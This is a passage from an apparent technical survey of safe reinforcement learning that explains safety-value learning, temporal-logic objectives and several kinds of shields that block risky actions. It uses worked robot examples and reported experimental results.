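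The equation in the loss was also not quite right, because it described a simplified car and left out both the noise and the movement of the road points ahead of the car. Without noise, the best possible outcome from each state is certain, so the exact solution would be 0 or 1 everywhere except on the ramp. Any probability in between elsewhere had to come from the simulated episodes, and it conflicted with the equation.

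DQN can make a policy look safer than it is because it takes the highest of several uncertain estimates. If two actions are both 95% safe and each estimate is independently 2 points too high or too low with equal chance, the higher estimate averages 96%.

A network can nearly satisfy the equation and still give a very inaccurate probability. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, show that training mainly on the equation can produce a nearly trivial solution. Every constant function satisfies the HJB equation exactly, and only the boundary conditions exclude the wrong constants. For example, a network could output 1 when no time remains and almost 0 when more than an instant remains. It would violate the equation badly only within that instant, which random test points rarely hit.

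Their remedy is to train on episodes first and add the equation and boundary losses gradually. The new version also covers reach-avoid tasks, in which the agent must reach a target without first entering an unsafe set and receives a reward of 1 on arrival. It handled a drifting problem with eight variables, including time, while grid methods can usually handle only four or five. The schedule for adding the losses needs tuning, so Hoshino and Nakahira had a large language model adjust it after each completed run.

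There is a theorem that converts a small equation error into a bound on the error in the probability. Wang, Chern and Nakahira (2024), in *Generalizable Physics-Informed Learning for Stochastic Safety-Critical Systems*, prove it for a fixed controller. If the network's average error is at most δ₁ on the boundary and δ₂ in the equation, and the functions involved don't change too abruptly, the largest error anywhere in the region is at most

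δ̃₁ + C·δ̃₂/σ².

Here δ̃₁ and δ̃₂ grow with δ₁ and δ₂, and C is a constant that depends on the region and the equation. For small δ₂ and d state variables, δ̃₂ is proportional to δ₂ to the power 1/(d + 2). Making δ̃₂ ten times smaller therefore requires an equation error δ₂ that is 10,000 times smaller with two variables, and 10¹⁷ times smaller with the car's 15. The bound also gets worse as the noise gets weaker, and is infinite for σ = 0, the value in the drifting car's equation.

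Even a small bound applies only to the safety probability of the policy the network has learned, and a safer policy might exist. The engineer would also have to establish the average errors over the whole region, because small errors at the training points may not be typical of the region.

Wang and colleagues found that using the equation improves predictions. They tested it on a one-variable system for which they knew the exact probability of returning to the safe set within a given time. They trained on only part of the range of states and times and measured the average error over all of it. The error was 0.015 for an ordinary network and 0.003 for one that also used the equation. They also prove that, without the equation, a network can fit the sampled part closely and be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere.

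*A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (2025) corrects the learned safety value after training, using conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives an error margin from fresh test samples. The value is adjusted by that margin, and the result holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Proofs for the trained network itself require a different kind of function, called a certificate.

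### Machines that never stop

A time limit suits tasks that end, such as taking a corner or making a delivery, but many machines run indefinitely. If every policy carries some risk at every step, the probability of staying safe forever is zero for all of them, so this probability can't rank them. Yet a policy with a 0.1% risk per step has a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps, while one with a 1% risk has a 0.004% chance.

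*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) distinguishes such policies by their long-run survival rate. If the number of states is finite and the robot can get from any safe state to any other without leaving the safe set, the probability of surviving n steps shrinks roughly like Λⁿ, where the survival factor Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between safe states. Λ is 0.999 for the first robot and 0.99 for the second.

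The method uses two controllers. An emergency controller chooses an action v to maximise Λ, assuming that the regular controller's action u is the worst one for safety. After each step from state s, the algorithm moves its estimate Q(s, u, v) towards

(1 if the next state s′ is safe, otherwise 0) × max_v′ min_u′ Q(s′, u′, v′) / Q_ref.

This is the undiscounted safety recursion with an added division by Q_ref, the estimate for one fixed reference state and pair of actions. Without the division, all the estimates would shrink towards zero, because survival becomes less likely with every step. Q_ref converges to the best achievable Λ.

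The regular controller learns more slowly and minimises the average cost of the task. It uses altered transition probabilities, which describe only runs that stay safe for a very long time. Its cost therefore doesn't include crashes, and safety depends on the emergency controller.

Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency estimates converge. If every safe state has an emergency action that keeps the next state safe whatever the regular controller does, the limiting policy stays safe forever with probability 1. They state that this guarantee doesn't cover exploration during training or a policy from a finite amount of training.

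Lin and colleagues tested their method on a 5-by-5 grid with three hazardous cells and on a car navigation task reduced to 169 safe states and one unsafe state. Across 100 training runs on each, the final policies had a violation probability of exactly zero over 60 decisions. They calculated this probability from the finite model, so it has no sampling error. Two earlier methods, RCRL and RESPO, had high violation probabilities and reached the goal less often.

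However, the emergency controller had an action that blocked moves into hazards by design, so the controller only had to learn when to use that action. The action made Λ = 1 achievable in both tasks. The tests therefore don't show how well the method ranks policies when all of them carry some risk, which is when a survival rate is most useful. The car task also breaks an assumption of the convergence proof, because some safe states can't be reached from others.

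### From "never unsafe" to temporal logic

Designers often want the robot to do more than avoid accidents. They might require it to keep visiting both the loading bay and the packing station forever without a collision. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such requirements. It combines statements about the current state with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". "Always safe" is one of its simplest formulas.

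The current position doesn't show which of the two places the robot has to visit next. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes the usual solution, which starts by translating the formula into an automaton. This is a small machine with a finite number of states that tracks progress. For the delivery round, it needs three:

- In state 1 it waits for the robot to reach the loading bay, then changes to state 2.
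- In state 2 it waits for the packing station, then changes back to state 1 and marks the round as complete.
- After a collision it moves to state 3 and stays there.

The robot satisfies the formula if it completes infinitely many rounds. An automaton with a condition of this form is a Büchi automaton.

The algorithm then combines the automaton with the MDP into a product MDP. Each state of the product pairs a robot state with an automaton state, so a warehouse with 100 positions gives 300 pairs. A policy for the product can choose different actions in the same position depending on which place comes next.

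The algorithm still needs a reward, and simply paying for each round won't do, because a run with infinitely many rounds would have an infinite total. One solution is to pay 1 − γ for each completed round and to discount only when a round is complete. A run with N rounds then earns

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹) = 1 − γᴺ.

If N is infinite, the total is 1. If N is finite, the total approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. The expected total therefore approaches the probability of satisfying the formula. For "always safe", every safe step counts as a round, and the total is 1 minus the discounted failure value from before.

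A discount factor that is too low can favour the wrong policy. Suppose policy X always completes 50 rounds and then crashes, while policy Y goes on for ever with probability 30% and otherwise crashes before its first round. X never satisfies the formula, but with γ = 0.99 it earns 0.39 and Y earns 0.30. With γ = 0.999, X earns 0.05, so Y correctly ranks higher. How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. Shao criticises existing methods on this point, because their proofs of optimality rely on settings that nobody knows how to choose in practice.

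### Why no fixed amount of data is enough

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee would avoid these limits by giving a number of samples after which, with high confidence, the algorithm's policy is within a small error of the best one. This number could depend on the size of the MDP, the error and the confidence, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that no such guarantee exists for any infinite-horizon LTL formula, including "always safe" and "eventually reach the goal" with no deadline. Such a guarantee does exist for every finite-horizon formula, meaning one that can be decided within a fixed number of steps.

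For example, a robot might have two charging bays, one perfectly safe and the other with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident at each step. The probability of staying safe for ever is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. After 10,000 steps in each bay, there is a 99% chance that the robot has had no accident, in which case the data can't distinguish the bays. More data would help with this pair, but for any fixed number of samples, the accident probability could be so small that the robot would probably still have had no accident.

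With a limit of 100 steps, the wrong choice lowers the safety probability by at most 0.0001, so the algorithm doesn't need to distinguish between the bays. Discounting has a similar effect. Both make the problem learnable by giving the distant future less weight, or none. The designer has to decide whether that is acceptable for the particular machine.

Researchers who keep the infinite horizon have to weaken the guarantee or assume more about the MDP. Shao weakens the guarantee, with an algorithm that is provably optimal and needs fewer samples than earlier methods. Because the automaton is known, the algorithm can reuse each observed step by computing what it would have meant in every other automaton state. But under the 2021 theorem, no proof of optimality can give a number of samples that is enough for every MDP. Lin and colleagues' guarantee has the same limitation because it holds only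 for the policy reached after unlimited training.

The second approach is to assume a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. If every possible accident has a probability of at least 1% per step, taking an action about 300 times in a given state without an accident is enough to rule one out there with 95% confidence. If the bound is one in a million, the same test takes about three million steps.

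## Shields that block risky actions, and why a local threshold does not bound total risk

An engineer who can compute the risk of every action can train the agent to maximise reward alone and use a shield to block unsafe actions. Building the shield requires a model of the machine and its surroundings but no knowledge of the agent, so the same shield works with any learning algorithm.

### Classical shields

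In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields from formal verification into RL. The designer supplies a safety specification in temporal logic and a simplified finite-state model that covers every possible outcome of each action, without probabilities. Software then solves a game in which the agent picks the actions and an opponent picks the outcomes. The agent's winning region contains the states from which it can stay safe for ever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in this region.

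In their example, a controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nothing flows out.

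A shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or override an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. An overriding shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, if the model is complete, every shielded run satisfies the specification and the shield blocks an action only when necessary. In at least one environment that fits the model, a violation would have positive probability after a blocked action, whatever the agent did next.

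However, the model has no probabilities, so a one-in-a-million accident counts as much as a likely one. If every action carries some risk, the winning region is empty and no classical shield exists. The two-route robot therefore has no classical shield, because even its long route has a 1% collision risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) extends the classical shield to such cases by allowing only the actions with the lowest achievable risk. The robot must then always take the long route, even if the designer would accept a 2% risk.

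### δ-shields compare each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, add probabilities to the model, which turns it into an MDP. Let risk(s, a) be the probability of a violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. It is the average of β(s′) over the possible next states s′, where the minimum violation probability β comes from a Bellman equation. The shield allows action a if

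κ × risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s.

With κ = 1, the agent may take only the safest actions, and with κ = 0 it may take any. With κ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. Jansen and colleagues write this factor as δ and call the method a δ-shield, but the factor is not a violation limit. They chose a relative rule because a fixed threshold could leave the agent with no allowed action in a dangerous state.

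They tested the shield on Pac-Man, where the agent collects dots in a maze and must avoid ghosts. They first learned how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. Safety depends on the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, not the remaining dots, so leaving out the dots reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They calculated the risk only ten steps ahead, separately for each ghost, and then combined the results. This took almost six hours on a single processor core for the largest maze.

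The results cover 300 training episodes:

| Maze and number of ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 × 7, one | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6, two | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10, three | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25, four | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield improved every score, but the ghosts still caught the agent in 16% of episodes in the easiest maze and in every episode in the hardest. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded. Calculating each ghost's risk separately may also have contributed, because the best escape from one ghost can lead towards another.

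In a second test, a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with others. It completed 16% of its episodes without a shield and 71% with a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit.

### Two acceptable steps with an unacceptable total

A δ-shield evaluates each action separately, as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose the warehouse robot has to cross two intersections. At each one, the risk of a collision is 3% if it drives slowly and 6% if it drives fast. The designer sets κ = 0.5 and wants a total risk of at most 10%.

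At the second intersection, the shield compares 0.5 × 6% for driving fast with 3% for driving slowly. The two are equal, so it allows the fast action. At the first intersection, each action's risk also includes the risk of crossing the second one slowly. The total is 1 − 0.97 × 0.97 = 5.9% for driving slowly and 1 − 0.94 × 0.97 = 8.8% for driving fast. Since 0.5 × 8.8% = 4.4% is less than 5.9%, the shield allows the fast action here too.

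| Fast crossings | Total risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9% |
| One | 8.8% |
| Two | 11.6% |

An agent that drives fast twice therefore breaks the 10% limit without the shield ever intervening.

Any κ above 0.5 and up to 0.67 would fix this case by blocking the fast action at the second intersection but not at the first, which keeps the total risk at 8.8%. But as with a penalty weight, the designer can find this range only by analysing the whole task, and the range changes with the risks and the number of intersections.

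Longer sequences can be much worse. Suppose the robot enters a crowded aisle where turning back at the entrance has a 0.1% risk, and that risk doubles with every metre further in. With κ = 0.5, the shield allows each additional metre because moving forward only doubles the lowest achievable risk. After seven metres, even turning back immediately has a 12.8% risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation very likely.

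Heck and colleagues prove that for every κ and every violation limit strictly between 0 and 1, a δ-shield can be both too lenient and too strict:

- It can allow an action that makes the limit impossible to meet. If the limit is 10% and the available actions have risks of 10% and 14%, a shield with κ = 0.5 allows both.
- It can block an action even though no policy could break the limit. If one action has no risk and the other has a 10% risk, the shield blocks the second for any κ above zero, because κ × 10% is more than 0.

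### What a shield has to remember

At the two intersections, a better rule is to allow a fast second crossing only after a slow first one. This keeps the total risk at or below 8.8%. A δ-shield can't apply this rule, because its decision at the second intersection doesn't depend on what happened at the first.

Heck and colleagues therefore define a shield as a function of the history and the agent's proposed choice. This choice is a set of probabilities for the available actions, since many RL policies act at random. The history records these probabilities as well as the actions the agent took.

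The probabilities matter because the limit applies to the policy as a whole. If the robot always drives fast at the second intersection, its total risk is 9.9% when it drives fast at the first 40% of the time, and 10.2% when it does so 50% of the time. A shield that recorded only the action could not tell these two policies apart after a fast first crossing.

### The coin flip that no shield can solve

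An ideal shield would make every policy meet the violation limit and leave every policy that already meets it unchanged. The classical shield does both when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield can do both.

Translated to a warehouse, their example has a lift that takes the robot to the upper or lower floor with equal probability. On each floor, the robot can either act cautiously, with no risk, or act recklessly and be certain to collide. The violation limit is 50%.

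| Reckless on | Violation probability | Meets the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither floor | 0% | Yes |
| Upper floor only | 50% | Yes |
| Lower floor only | 50% | Yes |
| Both floors | 100% | No |

Suppose the robot arrives on the upper floor and proposes the reckless action. If the shield blocks it, it interferes with the policy that is reckless only on the upper floor, even though that policy meets the limit. If the shield allows the action, it must block the reckless action on the lower floor, because otherwise an agent that is reckless on both floors would always crash. But then it interferes with the policy that is reckless only on the lower floor.

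More memory doesn't help, because the missing information is about a floor the robot hasn't visited. A limit of zero avoids the problem because a policy can meet it only by being safe on both floors, so the shield can check each floor separately.

The argument also works for lower limits. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the robot crashes before reaching the lift with probability 5%, reaches the lift with probability 10%, and otherwise parks safely. It meets the limit if and only if its risk after taking the lift is at most 50%, so the same dilemma arises.

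The theorem would not apply if an engineer gave the shield the agent's complete policy and calculated that policy's total risk in advance. But the engineer would have to repeat the calculation after every training update, and the shield would no longer work independently of the agent.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues propose two shields, each of which has one of the ideal shield's two properties. The shields are based on different assumptions about situations that didn't occur.

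The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in all of them. It keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken:

extra risk = Σ P(history up to step t) × [risk(s_t, d_t) − β(s_t)].

Here d_t is the agent's choice at step t, and its risk is the average risk of the actions it might select. The shield allows the choice if the total is at most δ − β(s_0), the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable risk. Otherwise it permits only the safest actions.

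At the two intersections, this gap is 10% − 5.9% = 4.1 percentage points. A fast first crossing uses 2.9 points. A fast second crossing would use another 2.8 points (0.94 × 3), because the robot reaches the second intersection with a probability of 94%. The total would be 5.7 points, which is more than 4.1, so the shield blocks the fast second crossing.

The same rule fails after the coin flip. The allowance is 50 points, and the reckless action uses 0.5 × 100 = 50 points on either floor, so the shield allows it on both and the robot always crashes. The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it guarantees only that the choices in any one run could have come from such a policy.

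The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else and allows riskier actions only after safe choices have lowered this worst-case risk enough. At the intersections, the highest possible risk is 11.6%, which is 1.6 points above the limit. A slow first crossing lowers it by 2.8 points, so the robot may then drive fast. A fast first crossing doesn't lower it, so the shield replaces it with a slow one, even though driving fast and then slowly would have met the limit. After the coin flip, this shield blocks the reckless action on both floors. Every shielded policy meets the limit, but the shield may block many acceptable options.

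### Saturated shields

The saturated shield, as Heck and colleagues call it, lies between these two. It guarantees that the violation limit is met, and no other shield with this guarantee allows all the same policies and more.

After the coin flip, one saturated shield allows the reckless action only on the upper floor and another only on the lower floor. Others mix the two, for example by allowing it with a probability of up to 30% on the upper floor and up to 70% on the lower floor, for a total risk of at most 50%. None of these shields is more permissive than the others, since each allows policies that the others block. The designer or the software has to decide in advance how to divide the permitted risk, and shields with a risk budget make this decision explicit.

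Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that some policy can meet. For MDPs in which runs can return to earlier states, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it provides no method for building one.

### Building a shield from recorded behaviour

Their practical method starts with a classical shield and adds permissions one at a time. In the offline version, the designer supplies a log of histories and the choices an agent made after them. The software then repeats three steps:

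1. It takes the next history and choice from the log and provisionally allows that choice, along with the choices leading up to it.
2. It calculates the highest violation probability of any policy that the enlarged shield would allow, assuming the safest actions wherever the shield has no further permissions.
3. It keeps the new permission if this probability is at most δ and discards it otherwise.

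If the coin-flip robot's log begins with the reckless action on the upper floor, the software calculates a worst-case risk of 50% and accepts the action. Adding the reckless action on the lower floor would raise the worst-case risk to 100%, so the software rejects that action. The order of the log therefore determines which policies the shield allows.

The online version doesn't need an existing log. The first episode runs under the classical shield, and after each episode the software tries to add the choices the agent proposed to those the shield allows. The shield is therefore fixed during each episode and already meets the limit. However, it blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, even if the choice would have been acceptable.

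Updating the shield during an episode would avoid this delay but lose the guarantee. In the first episode, the robot would reach one floor and propose the reckless action. The software would calculate a worst-case risk of 50% and allow the action immediately. It would do the same if the robot had reached the other floor. The robot would therefore crash whichever floor it reached, even though each version of the shield would be safe on its own, because the coin flip would determine which version was used.

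### How permissive the new shields were

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management task and two drone-delivery maps. These tasks had between 15 and about 87,000 states. They ran each task with a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent that preferred safe choices and an agent that acted at random. They tried three limits per task, for 36 combinations in all.

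All four tasks had a policy with no risk, so the original δ-shield allowed no risky choices for any κ above zero. The more useful comparison is with an additive version, which limits how many percentage points of risk an action may add. This version exceeded the violation limit in 12 of the 36 combinations.

Each cell with a shield gives the violation probability, followed by the share of actions that the shield allowed:

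| Task and agent | Limit | Risk without shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 2% | 10.0%; 20% | 10.0%; 20% |
| Power management, greedy | 5% | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 4.7%; 84% | 5.0%; 85% |
| Small drone map, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 54% | 20.0%; 66% |
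| Large drone map, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% | 20.0%; 74% |
| Small drone map, random | 20% | 96.2% | 0%; 72% | 5.2%; 84% | 0%; 72% | 0%; 72% |

For the greedy agents, the offline shield used almost all of the permitted risk and allowed far more actions than the classical shield in three of the four tasks. The online shield did nearly as well without a log. On the large drone map, the additive δ-shield happened to meet the limit and allowed more actions than either, but its rule did not guarantee that result.

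With the random agent on the small drone map, the new shields were no more permissive than the classical one, probably because each permission applies to a particular history and a random agent rarely repeats a long one. A memoryless version of the offline shield, which ignores the history, did better there, allowing 81% of actions at a risk of 2.7%. In the corridor, however, the memoryless version allowed the greedy agent only 2% of actions under the 10% limit.

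The same difficulty could arise during training, when the agent explores and its action probabilities change with every update. The experiments don't test this, because the three agents didn't learn while the shield was in place. The experiments also measured the share of allowed actions rather than the reward.

The pessimistic shield hardly differed from the classical one in these tests. With the optimistic shield, the random agent on the large drone map violated safety in about 78% of episodes under each of the three limits.

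Speed was not a serious obstacle. The online shield made at least 700 decisions per second on every task with 50-step episodes. Longer episodes slowed it down, to about 300 decisions per second on the small drone map with 200 steps. No shield added more than about 430 MB of memory. All the risk calculations relied on exact transition probabilities, but engineers often have to estimate these from data.

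### Does a shield reduce the reward?

A common objection to shields is that they interfere with exploration and leave the agent with a worse policy, and Jansen and colleagues themselves warn that this may happen. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) answer this objection in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* for designers who want no violations at all.

Their theorem concerns a perfect safety filter. A safety filter does the same job as a shield but usually works directly with continuous states such as position and speed. A perfect one overrides an action only if it could take the machine out of the largest set of states in which the machine can stay safe for ever. The agent trains as if the filter were part of the environment and receives the reward for the action the machine actually carries out.

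Under these conditions, an agent that learns the best policy in the filtered environment gets as much reward as the best policy that never violates safety, provided the filter stays on after training. The agent also never violates safety while learning, and any RL algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards still converges with the filter on.

The result is plausible because the filter changes only unsafe actions. It makes every policy safe and leaves policies that were already safe unchanged. The policies available with the filter are therefore exactly the safe ones, so the best of them earns the same reward as the best safe policy without the filter.

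Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety Gymnasium tasks in which a simulated car must reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting a wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. In five training runs per task, this filter prevented every violation. The agent's final reward matched or exceeded that of CPO and soft actor–critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm, trained without a filter.

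On the circle task, the filtered agent learned faster and earned significantly more reward than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept it from wasting experience on crashes into the wall. A second filter relied directly on a learned safety value. Because that value was only approximate, the filter allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method.

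These experiments support the practical claim more directly than the theorem does, because neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. Even where the theorem applies, safety may reduce reward. The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best policy that never violates safety, and that policy may earn much less reward than one with a small risk.

The argument also cannot be extended to limits above zero in general, because it needs a filter that leaves every acceptable policy unchanged, and no filter can do this in the coin-flip example. Suppose the reckless action earns 10 on the upper floor and 1 on the lower floor before the crash, while the cautious action earns nothing. With a limit of 50%, the best policy is reckless only on the upper floor and earns 5 on average. If the log started with the lower floor, the saturated shield would permit the reckless action only there, and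 the agent could earn at most 0.5 on average, however long it trained.

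## Shields that carry a risk budget

In the coin-flip example, no shield could enforce a 50% limit and also leave every acceptable policy unchanged, because it had no information about what the agent would have done on the other floor. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by making the agent declare in advance, at each step, how much risk it may take from each state it could reach next. The shield checks that these amounts fit within a risk budget q, which is the violation probability the agent is still allowed. The budget starts at the violation limit δ and becomes part of the agent's state.

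The shield needs the transition probabilities of everything that affects safety, but it doesn't need the rewards.

### An upper bound on the lowest achievable risk

Before training starts, software has to calculate β(s), the minimum violation probability from each state. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, gives the exact answer but is slow for large MDPs. Most engineers use value iteration instead. It starts with β = 1 in unsafe states and β = 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly replaces the value of every safe state with

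min_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′).

After n rounds, the value is the lowest achievable probability of a violation within n steps. It approaches the true β from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate.

The error can be large even when the values seem to have settled. Suppose that at each step, a robot in a corridor has a 1% chance of colliding and a 1% chance of reaching the exit, and otherwise stays in the corridor. The true β is 50%, but after n rounds the calculated value is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ). If an engineer stops the calculation when a round changes the value by less than 0.001, the result is about 45%. A shield that relied on this result might let the robot enter the corridor with a budget of 46%, even though no behaviour could then keep the risk within that budget.

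Sound value iteration avoids this by also bounding β from above. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a version called interval iteration, which runs a second sequence that starts at 1 in every state not already known to be permanently safe. In the corridor, the upper values are 0.5 × (1 + 0.98ⁿ). After 228 rounds the two sequences are less than 0.01 apart, and the shield uses the upper one. The upper sequence can get stuck in states where the robot can stay for ever, such as the charging bay whose value could be any number, so these states need separate treatment. The tasks in the paper were simple in this respect.

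The upper bound β must also be chosen so that, in every safe state s, at least one action leads to next states whose bounds average no more than β(s). An agent whose budget is at least β(s) then always has an action that the shield will accept.

### Paying for two crossings

In the enlarged MDP, each state is a pair (s, q). The agent chooses probabilities for the ordinary actions and a budget α(s′) for every possible next state. The shield admits the choice if

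- no next budget α(s′) is below β(s′), and
- the next budgets average at most q, weighted by how likely each next state is.

An unsafe state has β = 1, so its budget must also be 1. A 6% risk of a collision therefore uses 6 percentage points of the budget. When the robot arrives in s′, the declared α(s′) becomes its new q.

At the two intersections from the previous section, the collision risk is 3% if the robot drives slowly and 6% if it drives fast, and the limit is 10%. If the robot drives fast at the first intersection, the second condition is

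0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × α ≤ 0.10,

so it can have a budget of at most 4.3% at the second. Driving fast there with probability x carries a risk of 3% + 3%·x, which fits the budget if x is at most 0.42. If the robot crosses the first intersection slowly, up to 7.2% remains and it may always drive fast at the second.

| First crossing | Largest budget left | Fast second crossing allowed | Highest total risk |
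| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 7.2% | Always | 8.8% |
| Fast | 4.3% | With probability up to 42% | 10% |
| Fast with probability 42% | 6.0% | Always | 10% |

In the last row, the robot has 6% left whichever way it crossed, because the shield deducts risk according to the probabilities the agent chose, not the action drawn from them.

A shield without a budget can't make these distinctions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield that ignores past risk to keep the calculation manageable. It allows an action if the agent can still keep the risk over the next few steps below a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, it would allow both fast crossings, as the δ-shield did. The agent may reach states where no action meets the threshold, and the shield then allows actions about as safe as the safest one.

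A neural network needs a fixed format for its choices, but the number of admissible mixtures varies from state to state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore have the agent name a preferred action and an alternative. If the preferred action fits the declared budgets, the agent takes it. If only the alternative fits, the shield mixes the two and gives the preferred action the highest probability the budget allows. For example, after a fast first crossing, a robot that prefers to drive fast and names driving slowly as its alternative would drive fast with probability 0.42. If neither action fits, the shield uses a weighted average of the admissible mixtures.

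### Why every policy meets the limit

The safety theorem covers every policy in the enlarged MDP that chooses from the current state and budget, however badly trained. Let v_n(s, q) be the probability that such a policy reaches an unsafe state within n steps. The proof shows by induction that v_n(s, q) ≤ q:

1. With no steps left, a safe state has v_0 = 0, which is at most q. An unsafe state has v_0 = 1, which equals its budget.
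2. Suppose the claim holds for n steps. The probability of a violation within n + 1 steps is the average of v_n over the next states. This is at most the average of their budgets, which the shield has checked is at most q.
3. The claim therefore holds for every n, and also for the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

Since the budget starts at δ, the violation probability is at most δ.

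The proof assumes nothing about the agent except that each of its choices passed the check. It therefore applies to an untrained network as much as to the final one, even if the network's weights change during an episode. In Heck and colleagues' method, a mid-episode change could break the limit because the shield itself changed, whereas here the shield's rules stay the same throughout training.

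Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that their agent incurs no constraint violations during training, but it can still have accidents. One of their tasks has a 5% limit, episodes of at most 100 steps and 25,000 training steps. That makes at least 250 episodes, so the limit permits a dozen accidents or more.

### How declaring the split preserves reward

When the robot enters the lift in the coin-flip example, its budget is 50% and each floor is equally likely, so the budgets it declares for the two floors can average at most 50%. It can declare 100% for the upper floor and 0% for the lower one, or the reverse, or 30% and 70%. To be reckless on a floor with certainty, the robot needs a budget of 100% there, and it can't declare that for both floors because the average would be 100%. The robot can therefore follow any policy that meets the limit.

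Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem still holds, because it concerns shields that see only the history and the agent's current proposal. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield also receives a commitment about the floor the robot won't visit. The disadvantage is that the shield no longer works with an unmodified agent, because the agent must learn how to divide its risk budget.

Learning how to divide the budget can increase the agent's reward. With the earlier rewards of 10 and 1 for recklessness, the agent can learn to use its whole budget on the upper floor and earn the best possible average of 5. A saturated shield built from an unlucky log would rule this out.

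The same idea gives the general result. Suppose a policy meets the limit, and the budget declared for each next state is the policy's true violation probability from there. These budgets average to the policy's current violation probability and are never below the true β, so the shield admits the policy unchanged. With an exact β, the best policy in the enlarged MDP therefore earns as much as the best policy that meets the limit in the original one.

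If the shield uses an upper bound instead, the agent may lose reward, because the shield rejects policies whose risk falls below the bound in some state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this loss disappears as the bound approaches β, provided some policy has a violation probability strictly below δ. This condition fails when the limit equals the lowest achievable risk, which is 5.91% at the two intersections. Any bound that is even slightly too high then exceeds the limit at the start, so the shield doesn't exist.

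The theorem describes the best policy, which training may not find. The enlarged MDP has more states and many more choices, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that the agent may learn more slowly than with other safe RL methods.

### Tests against CPO and PPO-Lagrangian

The experiments combined the shield with ordinary PPO on six tasks:

| Task | States relevant to safety | Violation limit | Training steps |
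| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.1% | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, small map | 81 | 5% | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, large map | 900 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 each | 1% | 200,000 each |
| Pac-Man, one ghost | about 100,000 | 1% | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty, but it may use the fast refill at most 20 times in 40 steps. In the colour-bomb task, it crosses a grid to a goal worth a reward of 1 while avoiding bombs, and 10% of its moves go in a random wrong direction. The bridge task also has a grid and a goal worth 1, but the agent has to avoid lava, and 4% of its moves go in a random wrong direction.

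The shielded agent stayed within the limit on every task, during and after training, and earned close to 1 on all four grid maps. It usually learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield. The gap was larger on the bridge tasks, because unshielded PPO immediately learned to walk straight up past the lava, while the shielded agent had to find the safe route.

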